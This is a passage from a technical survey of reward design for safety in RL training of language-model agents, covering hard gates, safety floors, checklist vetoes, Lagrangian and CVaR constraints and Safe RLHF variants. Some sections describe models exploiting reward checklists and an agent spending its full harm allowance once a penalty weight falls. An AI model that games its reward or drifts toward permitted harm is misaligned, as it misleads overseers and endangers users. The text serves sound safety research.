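Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's content rules then compared the two versions' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower with safe-completion than with refusal training.

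The remaining failures were also milder. A model that graded only the unsafe answers rated fewer of them as moderately or highly harmful. On prompts about biological hazards, those two categories made up 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 42.7% from o3, though these two models differ in much more than their safety training. Under a graded score, an unsafe answer earns more reward if it is less harmful, which could explain the shift. The controlled comparison can't confirm this because, besides introducing the product $h \cdot s$, it replaced the rest of the safety training, including the example answers the model learned from before reinforcement learning.

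### Hard gates for financial advice and emergency medicine

*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B at Intuit, a maker of accounting software, to read a company's recent accounts and recommend one action to improve gross profit. A language-model judge checks ten quality criteria, such as whether the advice cites a concrete number or acknowledges its main risk, and the reward is the share of criteria the advice meets. A hard gate sets the reward to zero if following the advice would cause significant harm, for example by eliminating a main source of revenue.

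Some outputs score lower in this design than harmful advice, which gets zero. The model has to write its advice in a fixed machine-readable format, and output that a program cannot parse gets −0.5. Overlong reasoning also lowers the score by up to 0.2, so a harmless recommendation that meets one of the ten criteria after very long reasoning gets 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

GRPO preserves this order when it converts rewards into advantages. In a hypothetical group of twelve recommendations, ten score 0.9, one is harmful and scores 0, and one is unparseable and scores −0.5. The advantages are +0.44, −1.61 and −2.74, so training discourages the formatting error 1.7 times as strongly as the harmful advice. Ben Shoham and colleagues added the deductions because, in early runs, the reasoning grew until the output format collapsed. They could have kept both deductions and still ranked harm last by giving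 harmful advice −1 instead of 0.

The trained model met 9.51 of the ten criteria on average, compared with 8.46 before training and 9.37 for Claude Opus 4.6. The judge that scored these criteria had also supplied the training reward, so Ben Shoham and colleagues ran an audit that did not use the judge. They matched each recommendation to one of 60 business actions and looked up their statistical estimate of how gross profit had changed, on average, at similar companies that took that action. The share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect fell from 19.4% before training to 15.5% after. They credit the gate with this drop, but they did not train a model without the gate, so better scores on the ten quality criteria could also explain it. The audit also measures average changes in profit, so it may miss the rare recommendation that ruins a business.

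HealthCraft applies a hard gate to much longer tasks, in which an agent works in a simulated emergency department with 24 tools for reading and changing patient records. The 195 tasks have 2,255 criteria in total, 515 of them safety-critical. A typical safety-critical criterion is that the agent did not order a blood thinner for a patient who might have a torn aorta. Dent ran two then-frontier models three times on each task and scored many of the criteria with an only moderately reliable judge.

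| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one safety failure | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| Runs that met every criterion | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| The same, on multi-step tasks | 1.0% | 0% |
| Average reward | 0.634 | 0.546 |

Dent obtained these results by evaluating models and did not train any on the reward. Every run with a safety failure scores zero, so the averages imply that Claude Opus 4.6 met about 87% of the criteria in its other runs and GPT-5.4 met about 83%.

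Dent attributes the collapse on multi-step tasks to the gate, because these tasks contain so many safety-critical decisions that one slip usually cancels the reward for the whole run. This explains the low rewards but not the low pass rates. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, safety-critical or not, and the agents met only 40% to 60% of all criteria on these tasks, so they would have failed even without the gate. The gate reduced an average score of around one half to nearly zero. This makes little difference in a test, but in training it could remove most of what the agent has to learn from.

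### Vetoes in scored checklists

Li and colleagues compared a gate directly with averaging, although their vetoes are meant to prevent exploitation of the checklist rather than harm to customers. In one of their examples, a user asks for a sports broadcast script and the model returns Python code, which passes because the checklist only requires the output to be "a script". Their method detects such exploits by comparing the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer, then rewrites the criterion or adds a new one with a veto.

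Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B once with these criteria as vetoes and once with the same kind of criteria counted in a weighted average. The model trained with vetoes scored higher on all three of their benchmarks for following instructions and answering open-ended requests (5.3 against 3.4 on Arena-Hard, 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench and 2.91 against 2.80 on FollowBench). They explain that averaging lets a model make up for a violation by scoring well on other criteria.

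A veto also magnifies a mistake in its criterion. When the judge had to detect exploits without reference answers, outside models agreed with only 65.3% of its decisions, compared with 95.2% when it had them. The model trained on the less reliable criteria scored 77.4 on InfoBench, while a model trained on a plain checklist without vetoes scored 81.2. Dent found a similar problem in HealthCraft, where a software bug had made some safety-critical criteria impossible to satisfy. Such a criterion lowers every run's score by a few points in an ordinary average, but reduces every run's reward to zero when used as a gate.

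Other checklists cancel the reward under narrower or more forgiving conditions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei, 2026) cancels it if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so one partly met criterion does not cancel it. *V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists common mistakes for each question in advance, and an answer that contains one loses its credit for both the final answer and the checklist. Both methods train models to answer questions about images, and their main comparisons test the whole reward rather than the gate alone.

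*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores tool-using agents from −1 to 1 on each of four dimensions: the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the safety of the response, and helpfulness. The reward is the weighted average of these scores. If an agent fails a non-negotiable criterion in one dimension, it gets a penalty score for that dimension and keeps its other three scores.

This limits the effect of a wrong criterion, but it also lets the agent offset a failure with high scores elsewhere. If the penalty score is −1 and the dimensions have equal weights, an agent that makes a forbidden tool call but does everything else perfectly averages 0.5, the same as an agent that is perfectly safe but unhelpful.

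Even so, the reward lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score across four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy at ordinary tool calls fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Loye and colleagues varied the weights and removed whole dimensions, but neither study isolates the effect of the non-negotiable criteria.

| Design | Field | What sets it off | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dent | Emergency medicine | Any safety-critical criterion fails | The whole reward |
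| Ben Shoham and colleagues | Financial advice | The advice would do significant harm | All credit for quality |
| Yuan and colleagues | General chat | Any loss of safety score | A matching share of the reward |
| Li and colleagues | Instruction following | A veto criterion fails | The whole reward |
| Yu and colleagues (Huawei) | Questions about images | One essential criterion fails, or two are partly met | The whole reward |
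| Tian and colleagues | Questions about images | A listed mistake occurs | Credit for the answer and checklist |
| Loye and colleagues | Tool-using agents | A non-negotiable criterion fails | The score for one dimension of four |

### When harm ties with a harmless failure

As before, $u$ is 1 for a correct delivery and $f$ is 1 if the violation flag is on. A hard gate at zero then gives

$$r = u(1-f) = u - u f$$

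So the gate is a penalty equal to $u$, the reward the agent earned from the task. The penalty is zero when the task fails.

| Conversation | Gate at 0 | Floor at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answer, right day | 1 | 1 |
| Safe answer, wrong day | 0 | 0 |
| Double-dose advice, right day | 0 | −1 |
| Double-dose advice, wrong day | 0 | −1 |

If the gate sets the reward to zero, a conversation that leads a customer to take a double dose gets the same reward as one that leads to a parcel arriving on the wrong day. In a group of eight conversations with three safe successes, three safe failures and two dangerous conversations, GRPO then gives each success an advantage of +1.29 and each safe failure or dangerous conversation −0.77. If dangerous conversations get a reward of −1 instead, the advantages are +1.12 for each success, −0.16 for each safe failure and −1.44 for each dangerous conversation.

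The tie matters most on hard tasks. If a careful agent completes a task with probability $q$, it earns $q$ on average, while an agent that gives dangerous advice earns 0, so the reward for being careful shrinks as the task gets harder. Suppose the customer's order number is missing from the records and nobody can move her parcel. If six of eight conversations are safe and two contain the double-dose advice, the gate scores all eight 0, and the agent learns nothing from the difference between the safe and dangerous ones. The floor gives each dangerous conversation an advantage of −1.73 and each safe one +0.58.

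A gate at zero can also give a dangerous agent a higher reward than a cautious one. Suppose a cautious agent completes 60% of its tasks. A hastier one gives dangerous advice in 10% of conversations and completes 70% of the rest, which is 63% overall. Under the gate, the hasty agent averages 0.63 and the cautious one 0.60. With a floor at −1, the hasty agent's average drops to 0.53. If its harms were rarer, the floor would have to be lower for the cautious agent to score higher, as with any fixed penalty.

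A safety floor has to be lower than the lowest score a safe conversation can get after all other deductions. Loye and colleagues give −0.5 to a run that does not finish, so in a reward like theirs, a harmful conversation with a floor of −0.4 would score higher than a safe one that ran out of time.

The lowest score does not have to be negative, because GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a safe success, a safe failure and a harm have the same effect as 1, 0 and −1. HealthCraft avoids a tie between safe failures and harms, perhaps by accident, because its safety-critical criteria also count towards the ordinary score. A run that meets all of them earns something even if it achieves nothing else. With one safety-critical criterion in eleven, the worst safe run gets 0.09 and every unsafe run gets 0. Dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge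 this gap in a group that contained only those two scores, but the gap would stay small in a group that also contained successes.

### Slight and grave harms at the same score

A hard gate sets the reward to zero for every violation it covers, regardless of severity. If the pharmacy's gate covers both skipped confirmations and dosing advice, an agent that changes a delivery without asking at turn 2 has already lost its reward, so recommending a double dose at turn 4 doesn't lower it further. Finishing the delivery doesn't raise the reward either, whereas under a flat penalty the agent would still earn the point for finishing.

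One remedy is to keep the gate for harms that nobody can repair and to grade them below it. With a safety score $s$ for the recoverable violations and a severity $g$ between 0 and 1 for the unrecoverable ones, the reward could be

$$r = \begin{cases} u\,s & \text{if there is no unrecoverable harm} \\ -1-g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This puts a soft gate above the floor and a scale of severity below it. With illustrative values, the scores are:

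| Conversation, delivery on the right day | Score |
|---|---|
| No violation | 1 |
| Change made without confirmation ($s = 0.7$) | 0.7 |
| Home address read to a stranger ($g = 0.3$) | −1.3 |
| Double-dose advice ($g = 0.8$) | −1.8 |

The agent that skipped a confirmation now loses 2.5 points if it also gives the dangerous advice. A safe conversation with the wrong delivery day scores 0, which is less than the score for one with a skipped confirmation. A company that thinks an unconfirmed change is worse than a missed change would need different numbers.

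Graded severity scores also separate conversations in a group where all of them do harm. If four of eight disclose the address and four give the double-dose advice, a hard gate gives all eight the same score, so they provide no training signal. Graded scores give the disclosures an advantage of +1 and the dosing advice −1. Training then encourages disclosure, which is less harmful than the dosing advice but still should not be reinforced for long. Such a group is better treated as a sign that the agent needs examples of safe behaviour.

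### When nearly every attempt fails

A gate that requires many criteria to be met often cancels the reward. An agent that meets each of 20 safety criteria 95% of the time, independently, meets all of them in 36% of its conversations. At 80% per criterion, it meets all of them in about 1%. At that rate, 91% of groups of eight conversations would contain none that passed the gate. Every score in such a group is zero, so the agent learns nothing from it, even though the conversations may differ widely in how many criteria they met.

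Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, treats a reward stuck at zero as a standard failure at the start of training. Verma recommends training the model on good examples first, giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and making the rest of the reward depend on correctness only once the model starts to exploit a reward with several parts. The book is about mathematics, search and coding agents, and its gate checks correctness, but an agent that never passes a safety gate has just as little to learn from.

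Loye and colleagues found that a coarse reward can fail badly. In one of their baselines, an agent facing a harmful request earned 1 if it finished, refused and called no tools, and 0 otherwise. This worked fairly well on the two Qwen models, lowering Qwen3-8B's risk score from 52.7% to 24.2%. But a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, ended up repeating text or failing to call tools, and did so again when trained with two other random seeds. With the four-part reward, the same model could still call tools, and its risk score fell from 37.1% to 28.2%. The two rewards differ in several ways, so the lack of partial credit is a likely but unproven cause of the failure.

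#### Starting with examples

A warm start gives the agent enough safe behaviour for the gate to reward. Before applying the soft gate, Yuan and colleagues gave a model the content rules, had it write answers, and used a judge to discard the unsafe ones. They then trained on the remaining answers without showing the rules. The examples were full answers, general answers that left out the dangerous detail, and refusals that pointed to an alternative.

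For the pharmacy, a few hundred written conversations could show the agent telling a customer not to double her dose, calling a pharmacist, and then returning to the delivery. The return to the delivery matters because an agent that has seen only the handover may stop there. In Li and Shi's experiments, a single demonstration was enough to teach a procedure that the agent had not discovered with any amount of reward.

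#### Tightening the gate over time

A developer can also begin with a lenient gate and tighten it during training. One way is to raise the safety score to a power, $r = h \cdot s^{k}$, and gradually increase $k$. An answer with $s = 0.5$ keeps half its reward when $k = 1$ and about 6% when $k = 4$, and for very large $k$ only an answer with a perfect safety score earns anything. Another way is to start with a few criteria and add more once the agent regularly meets them.

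Li and colleagues also made their checklist stricter during training, but they revised it at every step. If the highest-scoring answer exploited a criterion, they closed the loophole. Otherwise they sharpened a criterion or added one, based on how that answer differed from the reference answer. The training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, when earlier prompts were repeated with stricter criteria, and then recovered. The model's win rate against reference answers from GPT-4.1 kept rising through all 300 steps. A model trained on a fixed checklist peaked around step 100 and then got worse.

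Being lenient about unrecoverable harms early in training may teach the agent habits that are hard to remove, even though the customers are simulated and no one gets hurt. Shen found that a penalty worked much less well on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. It therefore makes sense to apply the floor for the gravest harms from the first step, and to phase in only the criteria for recoverable ones.

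It is still an open question how strict the gate should be at each stage. Dent left the comparison of soft and hard gates in HealthCraft to future work, and lists it among the steps needed before anyone can claim the reward is safe to train on. A useful comparison would keep the model, tasks and starting point the same and change only the gate. It would need to count harmful conversations and completed tasks separately, because otherwise an agent that learned nothing under a hard gate could be mistaken for one that learned to be careful.

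## Limits on the rate of harm: constraints, averages and worst cases

Penalties and gates score one conversation at a time, and the rate of harm is then whatever training happens to produce. With a constraint, the developer sets the rate first. Training looks for the most useful agent whose average harm stays within a budget. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the average reward of a policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its average harm and $\delta$ the budget, the problem is

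$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \delta$$

Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process. It is the usual model of an agent acting step by step, but each step can incur a cost as well as earn a reward. For the pharmacy agent, the simplest cost is the violation flag. $J_C$ is then the share of conversations with dangerous dosing advice, and $\delta = 0.0001$ allows one in 10,000.

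### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and lets training choose its weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \delta\big)$$

Training alternates between two steps. It improves the agent for a while, subtracting the current $\lambda$ from the reward of every dangerous conversation. Then it measures the rate of harm and adjusts the weight, with a step size $\eta$:

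$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \delta)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 1%, $\eta$ is 20 and $\lambda$ starts at 1. Three updates might go like this:

| Measured rate of harm | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.0 | 20 × 0.05 = +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 20 × 0.02 = +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 2.4 | 20 × (−0.005) = −0.1 | 2.3 |

The developer doesn't have to know in advance how much reward the agent gains from the harm. Agent B's habit, for example, needed a penalty above 60. If agent B's rate of harm were over budget, $\lambda$ would keep rising until the habit no longer increased its reward. But a large $\lambda$ still has the side effects of a large fixed penalty once GRPO rescales the scores.

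The weight can also fall too far. If harm stayed at 0.5%, $\lambda$ would reach zero after 23 more updates, and a conversation with the double-dose advice and a correct delivery would earn full marks again. A very small budget also makes the updates erratic. With a budget of one in 10,000 and 128 conversations per batch, $\lambda$ falls by 0.002 after each batch without harm and jumps by about 0.15 after a batch with one harm.

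### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) brought this method to language models. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Each preference has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

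Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and labels. The cost is positive for an unsafe answer and negative for a safe one. Training then maximized the reward while a Lagrangian weight limited the average cost. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, human evaluators found the model more helpful and less harmful.

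Their first limit was stricter and required a cost of zero or less for every answer to every prompt. They replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Most later work either keeps this average and changes how training enforces it, or tries to restore some of the stricter limit's protection.

### A limit on vouchers in customer service

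The closest application to customer service is *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, from researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Its agent handles complaints about late, cold or missing food, and the only compensation it can give is a voucher, at most once per conversation. The constraint allows vouchers in no more than 30% of conversations.

A language model plays the customers, using 43 personality profiles derived from the company's anonymized chat logs. Each profile describes how the customer communicates, how readily they give information, how they approach a dispute and how easily they lose their temper. It also rates their cooperativeness from 1 (hostile) to 5 (proactive and patient). Each profile is paired with one of four demands, which range from insisting on a full refund to only wanting someone to tell the restaurant.

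The agent's reward at each turn has three parts. The first is the simulated customer's satisfaction rating, given at the end of the conversation. The second is a judge's score for the turn of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several principles, such as whether the agent gathered the facts before offering anything. The third is a penalty of $\lambda$ if the agent issues a voucher at that turn.

A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, the kind of mechanism that holds a thermostat or a cruise control at its target, sets the weight. If $e_k$ is the voucher rate at step $k$ minus the limit, the update is

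$$\lambda_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}\Big(\lambda_k + K_P\,e_k + K_I \textstyle\sum e + K_D\,\Delta e_k,\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\Big)$$

The $K_P$ term is the plain Lagrangian update. The $K_I$ term adds up all past excesses, so a small overshoot that persists gradually raises the weight. The $K_D$ term depends on how fast the excess is changing. If vouchers fall from 45% of conversations to 40%, the first two terms still push $\lambda$ up, but the third pulls it down a little because the agent is already improving. The weight starts at 0 and can't exceed 5.

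The tests used 80 simulated customers, three runs each, and two customer mixes. The harder mix had more uncooperative people who insisted on refunds.

| Agent | Satisfaction (1–5), hard | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Vouchers, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% | 2.32 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
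| Qwen2.5-14B, imitating good examples | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full method | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The larger trained agent kept to the limit and pleased customers most, while the smaller one exceeded it in both settings. A possible reason is that a different language model played the customers in the tests, and a constraint holds only for the mix of conversations used to measure it in training. The comparison with GPT-4.1 provides little evidence about constraints, because no agent can keep to 30% across conversations if it is told to control costs but not given a rate.

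Comparisons on the 7-billion-parameter model isolate the controller's effect. With no penalty, the agent gave vouchers in 38.8% of conversations and satisfaction was 2.60. A simpler method of updating the penalty weight lowered the rate to 34.5%. The full controller lowered it to 30.8%, with satisfaction of 2.74. A fixed penalty lowered it to 24.6%, with satisfaction of 2.52, and was the only one of the four that stayed under the limit. The paper counts the fixed penalty's result as over-suppression, which is probably right for vouchers.

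The training also carried over to τ²-bench, where the 14-billion-parameter agent's pass rate rose from 16.0% to 28.0% on airline tasks, from 17.5% to 24.6% on telecom tasks and from 44.7% to 47.4% on retail tasks. These scores measure task completion with no limit in force.

The "cost" in this work is an expense to the company. A voucher does not harm the customer, and the paper contrasts its budget with earlier limits on unsafe content. Behavior that could harm a customer is scored in the ordinary reward instead. In one example, the agent promises a refund it has no power to give, and the judge scores that turn 0 on all four principles. A high satisfaction rating can offset those zeros, and no constraint limits how often the agent makes such promises.

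An agent should also behave differently below a limit on harm than below a limit on expense. In two training runs that limited the voucher rate to 30% and 20%, the agent settled at about 28% and 20%. Around step 60 of the stricter run, it began giving more vouchers again until a second spike in the penalty stopped it. A company that budgets for vouchers expects its agent to spend most of the budget, but a pharmacy would not want its agent to drift back up to the permitted rate of dangerous advice.

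### When safe answers offset dangerous ones

Under a limit on average cost, a very safe answer can offset a dangerous one, because the cost model of Dai and colleagues gives safe answers negative costs. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of +5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this flaw "safety compensation".

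Peng and colleagues found a model in this position, with an average cost below the limit and nearly half its answers unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Their own method, rectified policy optimization, sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C, 0)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a single answer. In the example, the −10 becomes 0 and the penalty is $\lambda$ times 2.5. The weight $\lambda$ rises with every violation until it reaches a ceiling, and it never falls. In each batch, safe answers train the model only to be helpful, while unsafe ones train it both to be helpful and to avoid harm. The method divides the update from the unsafe answers by $1+\lambda$ so that they don't outweigh the safe ones when $\lambda$ is large.

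The table compares versions of Alpaca-7B. The first two columns come from the cost model, and the third comes from GPT-4's judgments of answers to a different set of prompts.

| Training | Average cost | Safe answers | Safe answers, GPT-4 as judge | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
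| Stepwise alignment | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Rectified policy optimization | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |

Safe RLHF met its average limit by a wide margin, yet more than 9% of its answers were unsafe. Stepwise alignment, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), also constrains average safety but trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other on pairs of answers. Peng and colleagues tested both models as released, so training differences other than the limit may explain part of the gap. On Llama3.2-3B, they trained every version themselves and the gap was larger, with 91.5% of answers safe under the rectified penalty and 76.7% under Safe RLHF. All of these tests used single answers to prompts, without tools or long conversations.

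The penalty depends on whether training removes the negative values before or after averaging. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In the example above, the average of −2.5 is under the limit, so the dangerous answer receives no penalty. The paper defends using the average by arguing that enforcing the limit on every answer makes training brittle because it focuses on the single worst violation. Peng and colleagues avoided that problem by penalizing the average size of the violations.

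For a service agent, a violation flag prevents this kind of offsetting, because no safe conversation can score below 0. An average of flags can still hide a high rate of harm on one topic. Suppose 1% of the pharmacy's customers ask about a dose. An overall budget of one dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations then permits a dangerous answer in one of every 100 conversations about doses, because conversations about moving a parcel carry no such risk and lower the average. A separate budget for each risky topic, calculated only over conversations in which the topic comes up, prevents this dilution.

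### Limits on the worst cases

If costs reflect severity, an average can also conceal how bad the worst conversations are. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst conversations, for example the worst 1%. Sort the conversations from the lowest cost to the highest, and let $Q_C(q)$ be the cost at the point where a share $q$ of them lies below. For a level $\alpha$, such as 0.99,

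$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 Q_C(q)\,dq$$

Three invented agents with the same mean cost over 1,000 conversations show the difference:

| Costs | Mean | Worst 1% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every conversation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 in 990 and 50 in 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| 0 in 999 and 500 in one | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |

The first agent, which perhaps makes every customer wait a little, would meet a limit of 5 on the worst 1%, but the other two would exceed it. The limit doesn't distinguish between those two because it applies to the average harm within the tail. A wider tail dilutes the harm further, so the developer has to set the tail's width close to the frequency of the harm.

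If each conversation is scored only as dangerous (1) or not (0), limiting the average score in the worst 1% of conversations adds nothing to a limit on the overall rate of dangerous conversations. As long as fewer than 1% of conversations are dangerous, that average is exactly 100 times the overall rate, so limiting one also limits the other. A limit on the worst 1% is useful only if the scores also reflect severity, so that disclosing an address and recommending a double dose of medication are scored differently.

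Some methods apply the same idea to the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximizes the average reward of the worst share of answers instead of all answers. For the pharmacy, the result would depend on how the reward ranks failures. A gate at zero would give wrong delivery days and double doses the same score of 0, so the worst 1% would be an arbitrary mixture of the two. With a safety floor, double doses would score lower and be the first answers counted in the worst 1%.

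Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of costs. They sort the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model's answers, and compare them rank by rank. The new model's costs must be lower by a set total amount, and weights determine how much each rank counts toward that total. Equal weights limit the average cost, while weighting only the highest-cost ranks limits conditional value at risk.

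Qwen2.5-3B was trained with several weightings. With all the weight on the tail, 97% of answers were safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Equal weights gave 92%, so the gain seems to come from weighting the tail and not from the new training procedure. As a developer would expect from a tail limit, the tail-weighted model's worst answers were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF, but its answers were more harmful on average and less helpful.

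The evidence from unfamiliar prompts is weaker. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the tail-weighted model's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Those rates varied by about seven points between training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. A weighting that rises gradually towards the worst ranks did better, with answers judged less harmful in 30.4% of comparisons and more harmful in 20.7%. The constraint also adds up the ranks where the new model improved but ignores those where it got worse, so according to the paper, the guarantee holds in full only if no rank got worse.

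A different kind of limit concerns how sure the developer can be. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some of the prompts before training. They train the model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, then run it on the reserved prompts and calculate an upper bound for its true average cost. With $m$ test answers, a mean cost $\bar{C}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the bound at 95% confidence is roughly

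$$\bar{C} + 1.65\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the bound is over the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Suppose the limit is 0, the mean cost is −1 and the standard deviation is 10. With 400 test answers, the bound is about −0.18 and the model passes, but with only 100, the bound is about +0.65 and the same model fails. In experiments on three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the procedure produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

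The option to return nothing is useful to a company about to release an agent. But the bound is on the average, so very safe answers can still offset dangerous ones. The bound also depends on the harm appearing in the test. If every test conversation has a cost of 0, then $s$ and the bound are both 0, even if the company tested only 20 conversations. The company has to work out separately how many conversations it needs to test before a rare harm is likely to appear.

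### Does a budget permit harm?

If the pharmacy has two million conversations a year and allows one dangerous answer in 10,000, it has planned for 200 dangerous answers a year. One can object that nobody may accept a number of injuries in advance, especially ones that a call to a pharmacist would have prevented. The usual reply is that a limit of zero is either impossible to meet or met only by an agent that does nothing.

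The reply is right that a literal zero is out of reach. A language model picks its words partly at random, so nearly every possible sentence has some small probability. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that never gives an unsafe answer notoriously challenging, if not impossible. But if the company measures harm against what a careful employee would have done, even an agent that does nothing would not meet a zero budget.

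Training can still aim for a budget of zero, even if no agent reaches it. Rectified policy optimization in effect does this, since its weight rises as long as any violation remains. It never reached zero, but it did not produce a model that refuses everything, and the helpfulness score rose on both models. The company needs a positive budget later, when it decides whether the agent is safe enough to release.

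The objection does apply to the Lagrangian method as usually written. While harm is under budget, the weight can fall to zero, and the agent may then use any harmful shortcut that raises its reward until the rate reaches the limit. The voucher agent used its allowance in this way. A company can remove that permission by giving the weight a minimum:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda_{\min},\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \delta)\big)$$

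If the task reward is 0 or 1, a minimum penalty above 1 for each dangerous answer keeps the safety floor in place even in a month when harm is under budget. The constraint can only raise the penalty above that minimum. The budget is then a ceiling on harm, and every dangerous answer is penalized.

Whether to release an agent that will still give 200 dangerous answers a year depends partly on the alternative. If the pharmacy's staff give such advice in three of every 10,000 conversations, or 600 times a year, then holding the agent back until it gives none would leave 400 more customers a year with dangerous advice. The 200 may include people whom the staff would have advised correctly, as someone who holds the objection can point out. But before anyone knows who they are, each customer faces a third of the earlier risk and has good reason to accept the change.

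This argument works only if the lower risk reaches everyone. If the agent misunderstands customers who write in a second language, their risk may rise while the total falls, and they have no reason to accept that. The company would need to measure the rate of harm separately for such groups, and few companies are likely to know even the overall rate for their staff. Even if the year's total stays within the budget, the company owes an injured customer care and compensation, because the agent could have sent her to a pharmacist.

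## Rare harms and mistaken judges

A penalty can teach an agent only if the harm occurs during training and the judge detects it. As the agent improves, the harm occurs less often. If the pharmacy agent gives dangerous advice in one of every 1,000 conversations, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-0.001)^8 \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8%. A run of 300 updates with 16 groups each would then include about 38 groups in which the penalty has any effect. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would include about four.

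*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast a bad behaviour fades in a simplified model of GRPO, where each attempt is either good or bad and earns 1 or 0. With a perfect judge, the share of bad attempts eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the amount of training. Reaching 0.01% therefore takes about ten times as much total training as reaching 1%. If the judge also rejects some good attempts, the share falls only in proportion to $1/t$, and reaching 0.01% takes about a hundred times as much training as reaching 1%.

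Rare harms are also hard to rule out by testing. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ conversations are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, a company needs this chance to be at most 5%, which requires about $3/p$ clean conversations. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 conversations. If one dangerous conversation turns up, the company needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

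### Training on the risky cases

The figure of 0.8% assumes that every task carries the same risk. Suppose that 1% of customers ask about a dose and the agent answers one in ten of them dangerously. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. But all eight conversations in a GRPO group share a task, so a group with a dose question has a 57% chance of containing a dangerous answer. If the developer puts a dose question in half the training tasks, about 28% of all groups will contain a dangerous answer, compared with 0.6% under the natural mix.

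The raw rate of harm in this training mix is 5%, fifty times the real rate. To recover the real rate, the developer measures the rate $\hat p_k$ for each kind of task and weights it by $w_k$, that task's share of real conversations:

$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k$$

Here that gives 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%. An adjustable penalty weight must also be adjusted using this corrected figure, or it will respond to a rate of harm that no real group of customers faces.

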